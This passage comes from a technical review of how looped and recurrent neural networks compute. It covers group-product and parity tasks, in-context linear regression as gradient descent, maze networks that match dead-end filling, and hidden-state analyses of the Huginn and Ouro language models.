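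Other training methods can also succeed on S5. In *Rotate the Loop*, Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026) trained looped models on sequences of 128 elements, with a random number of iterations up to 32. They compared a common way of carrying the state between iterations, which shrinks each number in the state by its own factor, with their own, which rotates groups of numbers to preserve the angles between stored vectors. After 32 iterations, models with the common design predicted the last product of an S5 sequence correctly 53% of the time on average, compared with 81% for one version of the rotating design.

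That version was already right 71% of the time after 16 iterations. A linear frontier would have to move eight positions per iteration, twice the fastest speed in the S4 experiments, to reach position 128 by then. These models may have learned a very fast frontier or something closer to a scan, and we can't tell which from their accuracy on the last product.

Once a model has learned a frontier, further training can change its speed. Zhang and colleagues took successful models and continued training them under a different budget:

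| Group | Change of budget | Successful seeds | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S4 | n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S4 | Logarithmic to n | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

These runs all started from a model that had already found the algorithm, so finding it still takes luck, but one lucky run can serve several budgets. The new models also have the weaknesses of the new budget. At length 32, the A5 models that were moved to the logarithmic rule reached 76% after 12 to 16 iterations and fell to 13% after 48.

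### Comparison with untied models

Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing weights leads training to the serial frontier. They compared tied models with two kinds of untied model, all with an effective depth of 12. One kind was as wide as the tied model, so it had many more parameters. The other was narrower, to keep the parameter count equal. The table shows accuracy at length 64, averaged over three seeds.

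| Group | Tied | Untied, same width | Untied, same number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| A5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The narrow untied models' accuracy of 0.05 on A5 is what a model would get by solving the first two positions and guessing the rest, so they didn't learn the task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight sharing is necessary for learning A5. But the untied models of equal width did better than the tied ones on both groups, so the narrow ones may have failed because of their width. All the scores are low, since 12 layers are too few for these frontiers to reach all 64 positions.

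The control also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show which algorithm the untied models learned. The evidence that ordinary transformers tend to use scans comes from other studies, such as the one by Li and colleagues, which used different models and training. Weight sharing plausibly favours a serial frontier, but a direct test would measure how the solved prefix grows in tied and untied models under the same training.

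### Predicting success on longer inputs

With some seeds, the model solves sequences of the training lengths but fails on longer ones. Zhang and colleagues asked which measurements at lengths up to 32 would identify these seeds. They trained 16 seeds in each of three settings and calculated each measurement's rank correlation with later accuracy, where 1 means the measurement ranks the seeds in exactly the right order and 0 means it doesn't help to rank them.

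| Measurement | S4, logarithmic budget | A5, proportional budget | Parity, proportional budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of length 32 the frontier finishes within the budget | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Frontier speed at length 32 | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

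Path independence is the tendency to reach the same final state from different starting states. The frontier measurements did best in all three settings, as expected if the state has stopped changing in most of the late iterations.

The A5 result is weaker than it looks because its seeds either learn the task or fail near the beginning, so any measure of success at length 32 would separate them. The paper doesn't compare its measurements with the obvious baseline, plain accuracy at that length. It also gives the longer input lengths as 64 and 128 in one place and 32 and 64 in another. If the second is correct, the predictor and the outcome both include length 32. The S4 result is more useful because the speed varied among models that had all learned something.

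The last experiment used the public prefix-sum benchmark, the bit-string parity task introduced by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The models trained on its official 32-bit strings, with n iterations for n bits. The scores are the share of strings with every bit right:

| Seed | 32 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
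| Third | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The successful seeds again had a linear frontier. They worked up to 128 bits, four times the training length, and began to fail somewhere between 128 and 256 bits. Models with the logarithmic budget failed at every length beyond 32. They have 12 iterations for 512 bits, so their frontier would have to advance about 43 positions per iteration.

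Looped convolutional networks solve the 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to locality. A convolution can combine only neighbouring positions, so distant ones can't interfere with the frontier, whereas attention spreads over more and more positions as the string grows. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, for example by restricting their models' attention to nearby positions.

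### A parity model with a four-state cycle

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) studies a different form of parity, in which the model reads a string of n bits followed by an equals sign and outputs only the parity of the whole string. The model has one layer with input injection and gives its answer after iteration n. Trained on strings of up to 21 bits, it got every 40-bit test string right.

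The analysis began with a measure of how much the training examples had influenced each iteration, based on the similarity of training and test gradients. On the alternating string 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., this influence rose and fell with a period of four iterations, as did the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one.

They then recorded the hidden state at the equals sign after each iteration. States four iterations apart were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction). The team also sorted the states into four clusters. After a short delay at the start, the model moved through the clusters in a fixed order and returned to the first. This is a limit cycle, in which the model keeps repeating a loop of states without settling on one.

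The standard machine for parity has only two states, even and odd. It changes state when it reads a 1 and stays put when it reads a 0. On the alternating string, it does the following:

| Bits read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bits repeat every two places, but each pair contains a single 1, so the parity flips with each pair and takes four places to repeat. A hidden state that held both the current bit and the parity would visit four combinations in turn. A two-state machine that read one bit per iteration would therefore produce the four-state cycle on this input. If it read two bits per iteration, the period would be two iterations.

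However, a model that ignored the bits and counted its iterations in fours would show the same cycle. It could even answer correctly, since the parity of an alternating string depends only on its length. A string of 1s would distinguish the two explanations, because the parity machine would repeat every two iterations while the counter would still repeat every four.

The proxy circuit that Kaissis and colleagues built provides some of this evidence. They replaced the model's output layer with a rule that finds the cluster nearest to the final state and looks up its parity in a table, which they filled in using only alternating strings. The rule was always right on new alternating strings, which a counter could also achieve, but it was also right on about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test strings. Because these all have the same length, a pure counter would end in the same state each time and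 be right about half the time. The final state must therefore depend on the bits, and on most strings it falls into the same clusters as on the alternating ones.

The proxy still uses the model to compute everything before the output. It shows that four clusters are nearly enough to read the answer from the final state, but not that the model steps between those clusters on an ordinary string. A tester could look for these steps by checking whether the cluster after iteration t gives the parity of the first t bits, then moving the state to another cluster and seeing whether the final answer flips.

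### Regression and gradient descent

Parity and group products have a limited set of possible values, while the intermediate values in linear regression are continuous and improve gradually. Each prompt contains examples (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and the model must predict y for a new x. The hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work them out from the examples.

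Gradient descent starts with an estimate of w and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If X contains the inputs as rows, y contains the outputs and η is a step size, then each step computes

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · Xᵀ(X·w(t) − y).

Suppose x is a single number and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the right weight is 3. Then XᵀX is 5 and Xᵀy is 15. If gradient descent starts from an estimate of 0 with step size η = 0.1, each step halves the remaining error. Newton's method can converge faster by repeatedly improving an estimate of 1/XᵀX, because each iteration squares the relative error. The closed-form solution divides 15 by 5, without iterating.

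| Estimate of w | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Newton's method, starting from 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.81 | 2.99 |
| Closed form | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

*Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) ran early probes of this kind of model. They trained a one-layer block with input injection on prompts with 40 examples of 20 numbers each. The block nearly matched the closed-form solution and a 12-layer untied model, with a twelfth of the untied model's parameters.

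After every iteration, they trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, to predict Xᵀy and the least-squares solution from the state. Xᵀy sets the direction of the first gradient step from zero, and the least-squares solution is the final value of w. As a control, they trained the probe on prompts in which every weight was 1 and tested it on prompts with random weights. A probe trained this way can learn about the inputs but not the hidden weights, and its error was higher.

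In the looped model, the error for both quantities fell with each iteration. In the untied model, it was lowest around layer 10 of 12 and then rose as the last layers shifted to other information.

These results suggest gradual refinement, but they don't identify the algorithm. Both targets stay the same throughout the loop, whereas gradient descent's estimate of the weights changes at every step. Any method that converges on the right weights would make the least-squares solution easier for a probe to read over the iterations. The two targets are also closely related. Xᵀy equals XᵀX times the solution, and XᵀX is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix when the inputs are independent random numbers, so a probe that finds one target also finds much of the other.

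The training also encouraged refinement. The loss compared the output with the right answer after each of the last 15 iterations, so a model had a lower loss if it got close early and stayed close.

Yang and colleagues concluded that their model hadn't found an algorithm that works for every input distribution. For example, it did worse than the untied model when they multiplied the inputs by 3. A model that had learned gradient descent with a fixed step size would fail in the same way, so this result isn't evidence against gradient descent. In the example above, tripling the inputs raises XᵀX from 5 to 45. With η still at 0.1, each step multiplies the error by −3.5, so the estimate moves further from the answer with each step.

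Stronger evidence for gradient descent comes from simpler models. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, analysed a looped attention layer without softmax or a feed-forward network. They proved that the weights with the lowest training loss carry out

w(t+1) = w(t) − (1/n) · A · Xᵀ(X·w(t) − y),

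where n is the number of examples. This is gradient descent with the matrix A in place of a single step size. With enough examples, A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which makes all directions converge at similar speeds.

In the experiments, A approached the predicted matrix. Models trained with two or five iterations also kept improving when they ran for more iterations, even on inputs with a different covariance. The theory guarantees this only if the new covariance is less than twice the training covariance in every direction. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover multiplying the inputs by 3, which makes the covariance nine times as large.

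The proof fixes most of the layer's weights, leaving only A and one vector free. When that vector is zero, any choice of A gives some form of gradient descent. Training therefore selects a good version of gradient descent from a family that consists almost entirely of such versions. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) pointed out that the original guarantee was no better than that for a single gradient step, and proved a tighter one under which two or more iterations beat a model without a loop.

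Two later papers extend the result. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) shows that training with more iterations pushes a one-layer linear model towards a general gradient-descent solver, which helps on unfamiliar inputs even when the training loss is already zero. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies looped models trained with 5, 10 and 20 iterations to find the weights behind yes-or-no labels. The 20-iteration model's learned matrices had the structure needed for a version of gradient descent that rescales each step.

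Related models without softmax have learned other procedures. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained one to fill in missing blocks of matrices and worked out its update rule from the weights. The rule is an iterative solver that, like Newton's method in the table, converges much faster than plain gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a model that mainly learned to calculate the closed-form solution.

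It is still unclear which of these a full looped transformer learns. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that standard transformers have softmax, feed-forward layers and normalisation, and that a model able to express an algorithm may not learn it from data. In late 2026, Le and colleagues were still proposing the most direct test, comparing the model's prediction after each iteration with that of gradient descent after each step. The test would have to go past the first two iterations, where gradient descent and Newton's method can give the same estimates. Le and colleagues also suggest varying the input covariance to test whether the learned update still works outside its training distribution.

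## Mazes: testing where the algorithm itself fails

Mazes provide the best example so far of a model that shares an algorithm's errors as well as its correct answers. The algorithm, dead-end filling, solves every maze without cycles (corridors that lead back to themselves) but fails predictably on mazes with cycles, and one well-known looped network fails in the same way.

A network's progress on a maze is also easy to see. The input is an image with white corridors, black walls, a green start and a red goal. The target is an image of the same size, white along the path from start to goal and black elsewhere. Applying the closing layers after each iteration therefore produces an image of the network's current answer for the whole maze.

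### The maze solvers of 2021 and 2022

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained looped convolutional networks on 9×9 mazes and ran them on 13×13 ones. Extra iterations helped the networks solve the larger mazes, but too many made their answers worse.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, named this problem overthinking. To prevent it, they added input injection, so that the network kept access to the maze throughout, and a "progressive" loss. This loss runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the result as a fresh starting state, and scores the output after a random number of further iterations. This discourages behaviour that only works at a particular iteration.

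The new networks still trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. On 59×59 mazes they averaged 97% accuracy after almost 1,000 iterations, compared with 83% for input injection alone and 0% for every network without it. They also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464.

Bansal and colleagues then disturbed the networks partway through solving 13×13 mazes. They added random noise to the state after the first iteration, replaced the state with zeros, or waited 50 iterations and swapped in the state from a different maze. The table shows the average number of iterations to a solution, with peak accuracy in brackets.

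| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Another maze's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection, ordinary loss | 27.7 (87%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| No injection, progressive loss | 16.9 (95%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Injection, ordinary loss | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Injection, progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

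The networks without injection were bound to fail the last two tests, since the state held their only copy of the maze. The networks with injection reached the right answer from almost any state. After 50 iterations, the team moved the goal two steps closer to the start, and these networks corrected the path within a few iterations. They evidently keep checking the state against the maze, but many algorithms could do that.

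### How dead-end filling works

A dead end is a cell with only one open neighbour. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that removing a dead end never affects the solution but may turn the next cell into a new dead end. Dead-end filling repeats this until no dead ends remain, but it never fills the start (S) or the goal (G). In the small maze below, # is a wall and a dot is an open cell.

```
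At the start    After 2 rounds    After 4 rounds
#########       #########         #########
#S.....G#       #S.....G#         #S.....G#
###.#####       ###.#####         #########
###...###       ###.#####         #########
#########       #########         #########
```

The side branch disappears one cell per round, starting from its tip. A maze without cycles is a tree, so every cell off the path belongs to a branch with a tip, and the method eventually removes all of these cells.

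Now suppose an opening joins the end of the branch back to the main corridor:

```
#########
#S.....G#
###.#.###
###...###
#########
```

Every cell except S and G now has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling removes nothing and returns all 12 open cells. Breadth-first search would still find the straight path of seven cells, so the two algorithms, which agree on the first maze, give different answers on this one.

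### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net. They also tested PI-Net, from a 2022 paper by Anil, Pokle and colleagues. PI-Net looks for a fixed point of its shared block with a numerical solver, instead of applying the block a set number of times.

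With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at each size tested from 9×9 to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59×59 and then declined. Like the training mazes, all these mazes had no cycles and started at a dead end.

The team first added cycles by removing each wall between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability, which they call percolation. DT-Net's accuracy dropped quickly, and running it beyond 30 iterations changed nothing. Dead-end filling would behave the same way, because further rounds have no effect once every dead end is filled.

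Knutson and colleagues then ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of different sizes and percolation levels. DT-Net's output was identical to the algorithm's on 98.8% of them, including mazes that both got wrong.

The most informative mazes have intermediate percolation, where the network has to remove long branches and leave the cycles alone to match dead-end filling. On a maze without cycles, dead-end filling is always right, so any accurate network would agree with it. At very high percolation, hardly any dead ends are left, so a network could agree by returning the corridors almost unchanged. DT-Net agreed with dead-end filling almost perfectly across the whole range, which is strong evidence that its outputs follow the same rule.

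PI-Net's agreement was low, partly because the measure counts even one wrong pixel as disagreement. Its outputs often looked like those of dead-end filling with some corridor segments missing.

Finding a path and removing dead ends give the same picture on a tree, so training never distinguished between them. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only on its training data.

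### A failure that dead-end filling doesn't share

The next test let the maze start at any cell. This makes no difference to dead-end filling. If S had a second, useless opening to its left, the method would fill that opening and return the same path. But on 9×9 mazes without cycles, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94.

The drop is probably larger than these figures suggest, because a randomly chosen start is sometimes still at a dead end. If a fifth of the mazes had such a start and DT-Net solved all of those, its accuracy on the rest would be 0.65. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of neighbours around the start increased.

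| Maze | Dead-end filling | DT-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles, start at a dead end | Right | Right |
| Cycles, start at a dead end | Keeps the cycles | Keeps the cycles |
| No cycles, start anywhere | Right | Often wrong |

The failures seem to come from how DT-Net handles the start rather than from the filling. Many mistakes were in the start cell or right next to it, and the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew. If each round of filling had some chance of going wrong, DT-Net would fail more often on larger mazes. But some outputs were missing large parts of the path, and Knutson and colleagues found no pattern that explained all the failures. They conclude that DT-Net has "approximately" learned dead-end filling.

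### Training on mazes with cycles

If the networks failed on mazes with cycles because they had never seen any, training on such mazes should help. The team trained new copies of DT-Net, a simpler fixed-point network called IT-Net, and an untied convolutional network with 30 layers. All the training mazes were 9×9, but their percolation levels varied.

Training with a percolation of 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. A 9×9 maze of this kind has 16 removable walls, so even this low setting would have put at least one cycle in about 15% of the training mazes.

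Knutson and colleagues took the sudden improvement as a sign that DT-Net had switched to a different kind of algorithm, but they couldn't identify one. The retrained networks generalised less well to larger mazes, and their mistakes no longer followed a recognisable rule. DT-Net and IT-Net did about equally well despite their different designs, so the training data seems to have mattered more than the architecture.

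Part of the difficulty of larger mazes may come from the test itself. A 59×59 maze has 841 removable walls, so a percolation of 0.01 adds about eight cycles on average, compared with 0.16 cycles in a 9×9 maze. At the same percolation, a larger maze is therefore harder both because of its size and because it has more cycles.

The failure to find an algorithm doesn't show that there isn't one. Knutson and colleagues report comparing the retrained networks with only one algorithm, dead-end filling, which a network that handles cycles can't be running. Breadth-first search is an obvious next candidate. A comparison with it would need to accept any shortest path, because a maze with cycles can have several.

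### Comparing the pictures as well as the answers

Knutson and colleagues say that a network "emulates" an algorithm if it produces the same final outputs. They distinguish this from a stronger agreement in which the intermediate states also match. Their own comparison tests only the final outputs, but they cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023), by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, as some evidence that DT-Net's intermediate states match those of dead-end filling.

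The Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an example of such a match, from 2023 work at the research organisation FAR AI. The author trained a network of Bansal and colleagues' design on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze, and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations. Dead ends turned dark first, while the start and goal turned bright, and both colours spread along the corridors. At each junction, the spreading paused until all but one of the branches had a colour. The junction then turned dark if those branches were all dark, and bright otherwise.

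The author wrote down this procedure before learning that it already had a name, so the theory is less likely to have influenced how the author interpreted the pictures. However, the evidence comes from only one maze, judged by eye.

Because of the architecture, the pictures would show gradual spreading whatever the network computed. Each iteration has five convolutional layers, and if each layer passes information one pixel, nothing can spread faster than five pixels, or two and a half cells, per iteration. But the architecture doesn't explain why the dark areas begin at the tips of the branches, which a search from the start would not be expected to settle first.

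For each cell that dead-end filling removes, a tester could compare the round of removal (1 to 4 in the side branch above) with the cell's convergence time in the network. If the network fills dead ends, convergence time should rise with the round along each branch, and the slope would give the network's speed in iterations per round.

The swapped-state experiment rules out plain dead-end filling, the simplest version of the algorithm. Dead-end filling only closes cells, so if it started from another maze's state, it would never reopen a cell that the other maze had closed but this one needs. Adding a rule that reopens any cell with two open neighbours wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't repair a gap of two or more cells. Yet the networks with input injection recovered in at least 97% of cases.

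The procedure in the FAR AI post suggests a version of dead-end filling that would recover. Each cell would record, for each of its openings, whether the start or goal lies in that direction, and would keep updating this record from its neighbours. Cells with at least two such openings are on the path. In a maze without cycles, correct information spreads inwards from the dead ends and the endpoints and overwrites whatever the state held before. In a maze with a cycle, a signal from the start travels around the cycle and comes back, so every cell in the cycle looks like part of the path. This version would make the same mistakes as ordinary dead-end filling, so only an intervention could distinguish the two.

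A pixel can also look finished in the pictures while the network still needs to update its hidden state. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a released maze network that never loses a solution once it has found it. They froze each pixel's hidden state at the iteration when its answer arrived, by writing the same vector back after every later iteration. The network then solved none of 32 mazes. When they froze each pixel four iterations later, it solved all 32.

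The correct colour therefore appears before the rest of the computation can use the state. Zhou and colleagues found the same delay in looped transformers that simulate small state machines, where freezing the state immediately cut accuracy from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Tests that match rounds of filling to iterations should allow for a lag of a few iterations.

The recurrent network in *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) takes a maze as input and outputs only the next move. The paper plots how far the state at each position is from its final value. The area where the state had settled grew over the iterations, and the predicted move became certain at iteration 10, when the state near the player's position settled. The plots show when the state at each position settles, but not what the network has computed there.

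Their experiments also show that results can depend on the seed. They retrained Bansal and colleagues' network with ten seeds and got an average of 91% on large mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine nearly perfect networks and one that mostly failed would produce figures like these. Bansal and colleagues' averages left out networks that didn't reach 99% accuracy in training, which excluded one in five of their maze networks with input injection. The agreement with dead-end filling comes from a single trained network, and another seed could have learned something else.

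### What happens after the maze is solved

Bansal and colleagues observed that the state changed less and less with each iteration and concluded that their networks converge to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues checked this by running DT-Net for 3,400 iterations and analysing the last 400 states. In many runs, the distance between successive states levelled off above zero because the state was alternating between two points.

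The team classified a large number of runs using Betti numbers, which describe the shape of a set of points. With a ball around each state, B₀ counts the separate clumps the balls form, and B₁ counts the loops that surround a hole. Only features that persist over a wide range of ball sizes count. A fixed point gives (B₀, B₁) = (1, 0), a jump between two points gives (2, 0), and a jump between two closed loops gives (2, 2). The table shows DT-Net's results on 100 mazes of each size.

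| Long-run behaviour | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point (1, 0) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One loop (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two points (2, 0) | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| One loop and one point (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two loops (2, 2) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PI-Net reached a fixed point every time. This is less surprising than it seems, because its solver is designed to look for one.

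Knutson and colleagues found no relation between these behaviours and accuracy. DT-Net solved all the mazes while rarely reaching a fixed point, and PI-Net always reached one but missed some of the largest mazes, so a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. The results can't show much more, because neither DT-Net's accuracy nor PI-Net's long-run behaviour varied on these mazes.

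A network's hidden state can keep changing while its output stays correct, because many hidden states produce the same image. The training loss depends only on that image, so it doesn't favour any one of these states. Anil and colleagues had already found correct answers from networks that settled into limit cycles. They proposed that what matters is path independence, meaning the same long-run behaviour from every starting state, whether or not the network reaches a fixed point. They trained PI-Net for this by starting half of each batch from random states and the other half from zeros. The recoveries in Bansal and colleagues' experiments are also a sign of path independence, at least in the output.

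DT-Net's state jumps between two points, which affects several of the tests described earlier. A rule that stops the loop when the state barely changes would never stop DT-Net. Skipping one late iteration would leave the network at the other point, which gives the same correct picture, so a tester would still learn nothing about the algorithm from the skip test. Comparing successive states could mislead a tester in a new way, because the state keeps changing greatly long after the network has solved the maze.

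### Newer maze models

Researchers have tested recent models on harder mazes but have mostly measured their accuracy. The Maze-Hard benchmark has 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells, and the model must find a shortest path through each. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists scores of 74.5%, 85.3% and 86.73% for three recurrent reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, and 100% for its own planner. Dead-end filling can't choose between two routes, so researchers could look for its characteristic error in mazes with more than one route. The scores alone don't show whether any of the three models makes that error.

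*Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent model that may use a different procedure. The model receives an image of a 39×39 maze and predicts the full list of moves after each of 50 internal steps. It got the whole route right in 61.6% of mazes, compared with 37.4% for the earlier model it builds on. As it predicts the route, its attention moves along the path through the maze. This looks more like tracing a route than filling dead ends, but the model might have already worked out the route it traces. Redirecting its attention partway along the path would help to test this, because the later moves should change only if the model was still working out the route.

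## What recurrent-depth language models show

A tester who knows how dead-end filling works can predict which cells of a maze it will have closed after each round. Ordinary text rarely has known intermediate values like these, so some researchers have given looped language models small problems that do, such as an arithmetic problem with two operations. Others have used no reference algorithm and described how the hidden state moves, or when the predicted token stops changing.

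Looped language models also differ in whether they use input injection, which affects how easily they can rebuild a value that a tester has overwritten.

### Huginn and Ouro

Most of the evidence comes from Huginn and the Ouro models. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. The Ouro models come from Zhu and colleagues, whose construction for repeated squaring appeared earlier.

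| | Huginn | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the shared block | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Opening and closing layers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Iterations in training | Random, 32 on average | 8 at first, then 4 | 8 at first, then 4 |
| Total layers run, including opening and closing ones | 132 on average | 96 | 192 |
| Input injection | Yes | No | No |
| Training tokens | 0.8 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 7.7 trillion |

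OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may also be looped, but *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats its architecture as rumour.

"One step per iteration" would mean very different things in Huginn and Ouro. Each iteration of Huginn runs four layers, about as many as one step of the node walk took in the small models of Sesodia and colleagues. Ouro runs a complete network of 24 or 48 layers in each iteration, which is enough for several steps.

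A looped model doesn't necessarily use its loop. In one failed training run, Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn had learned to ignore the state from the previous iteration, so it predicted text equally well with one iteration or 32. The final model does depend on its loop. When it could write out its reasoning, it solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with one iteration and 34.8% with 32.

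The two models also had different training targets. Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the last iteration. Ouro's scored a prediction after every iteration. If ℓ(t) is the error in predicting the next token after iteration t, and p(t) is the probability that a learned exit gate gives to stopping there, the loss for each token is

loss = Σ p(t)·ℓ(t) − β·H(p).

H(p) is larger when the gate spreads its probability evenly, which keeps it from always choosing the last iteration.

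Suppose Ouro were learning the four-step node walk from 3 to 9. After iteration 2, its loss would be higher if it output node 6 than if it output node 9. Training therefore pushes the output of every iteration towards the final answer, even if the model keeps intermediate results elsewhere in its state. So when the logit lens shows the final answer early, that is weak evidence that the model computes no intermediate steps.

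### Orbits and drifting states

Geiping and colleagues followed Huginn's hidden state at individual tokens and plotted it along the six directions in which the states varied most. At many tokens, the state moved to a fixed point. At others it orbited, such as at the "3" in a maths question about a "3 egg omelette", and often at words such as "makes" and "thinks". At the word "wrong" in another prompt, the state drifted steadily in one direction, which they called a slider. Each token behaved similarly when the loop started from a different random state.

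They suggest that orbits could work like the periodic patterns that some ordinary transformers use for arithmetic, and that a slider could count iterations. These are reasonable guesses, but the evidence is a set of plots from selected tokens. Orbits also appear at "makes" and "thinks", which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to numbers.

Huginn applies the same block to the same encoded prompt at each iteration, with no marker for the iteration number, so if its whole state returns to an earlier value, everything after that repeats. Later laps of an orbit therefore contain no new intermediate results, and the orbit can't be a long algorithm in progress. At most, it could store a result or count iterations up to the length of one lap. A tester could investigate this by moving the state to a different point on the orbit and checking whether the prediction changes.

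Orbits and sliders are also rare. Blayney and Arroyo ran Huginn for 128 iterations on every question in the GSM8K test set and classified how the state at each token behaved. The result depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before the question.

| System prompt | Tokens without a fixed point | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short maths instruction | 0.01% | 0.45% |
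| Long description of Huginn's character | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues used the long description as the prompt for their orbit plots. Blayney and Arroyo chose their detection thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. Under other thresholds, though, orbits and sliders stayed rare, and the long description still produced more of them. Without a system prompt, fewer than 1% of the questions had a detectable orbit or slider, so orbits can't be how Huginn usually does arithmetic. By contrast, the state of the maze network DT-Net kept jumping between two points on nearly every maze.

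### Looking for an intermediate result

Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether Huginn works step by step. They used questions with three one-digit numbers and two operations, such as (9 + 8) × 2, for which the reference algorithm computes 17 and then 34. They instructed Huginn in a system message to give only the final answer and provided four examples of this, so any intermediate result had to stay in the hidden state. They ran the model for 16 iterations.

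Huginn answered 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. Lu and colleagues kept the 67 correctly answered questions whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. One example is 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7.

After each iteration, Lu and colleagues decoded the state at the last token and ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by score. If Huginn multiplied first and added later, the intermediate result, 6, should have moved up the ranking before the final result, 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few iterations. Lu and colleagues say the final result consistently ranked above the intermediate one, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the two swapped places at around iteration 6 in most questions. They suggest the swap could mean that the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but they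 didn't test this.

The two lenses disagreed across 100 questions, as they had in the earlier single examples. At the block's fourth layer, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens could begin a number, while almost none of the logit lens's could. At the first two layers, the logit lens gave many such tokens and the coda lens virtually none. Lu and colleagues therefore used the logit lens on the third layer and the coda lens on the fourth. One possible reason for the difference is that the fourth layer's output has to work as input to both the next iteration and the closing layers.

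They then tested whether more iterations could replace written reasoning on GSM8K:

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without written reasoning | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |

From eight iterations onwards, the score stayed between 59 and 65 correct answers out of 1,319. Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 24.87% with written reasoning, or 38.13% under a looser rule for finding the answer in the text. Geiping and colleagues list the same figures for the plain version of the test, but 34.80% and 42.08% for the version with chain-of-thought examples, so the true gap may be larger.

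This is good evidence that Huginn can't solve most of these multi-step problems in its hidden state, however long it runs. It is weaker evidence about how the model answers the questions it can handle.

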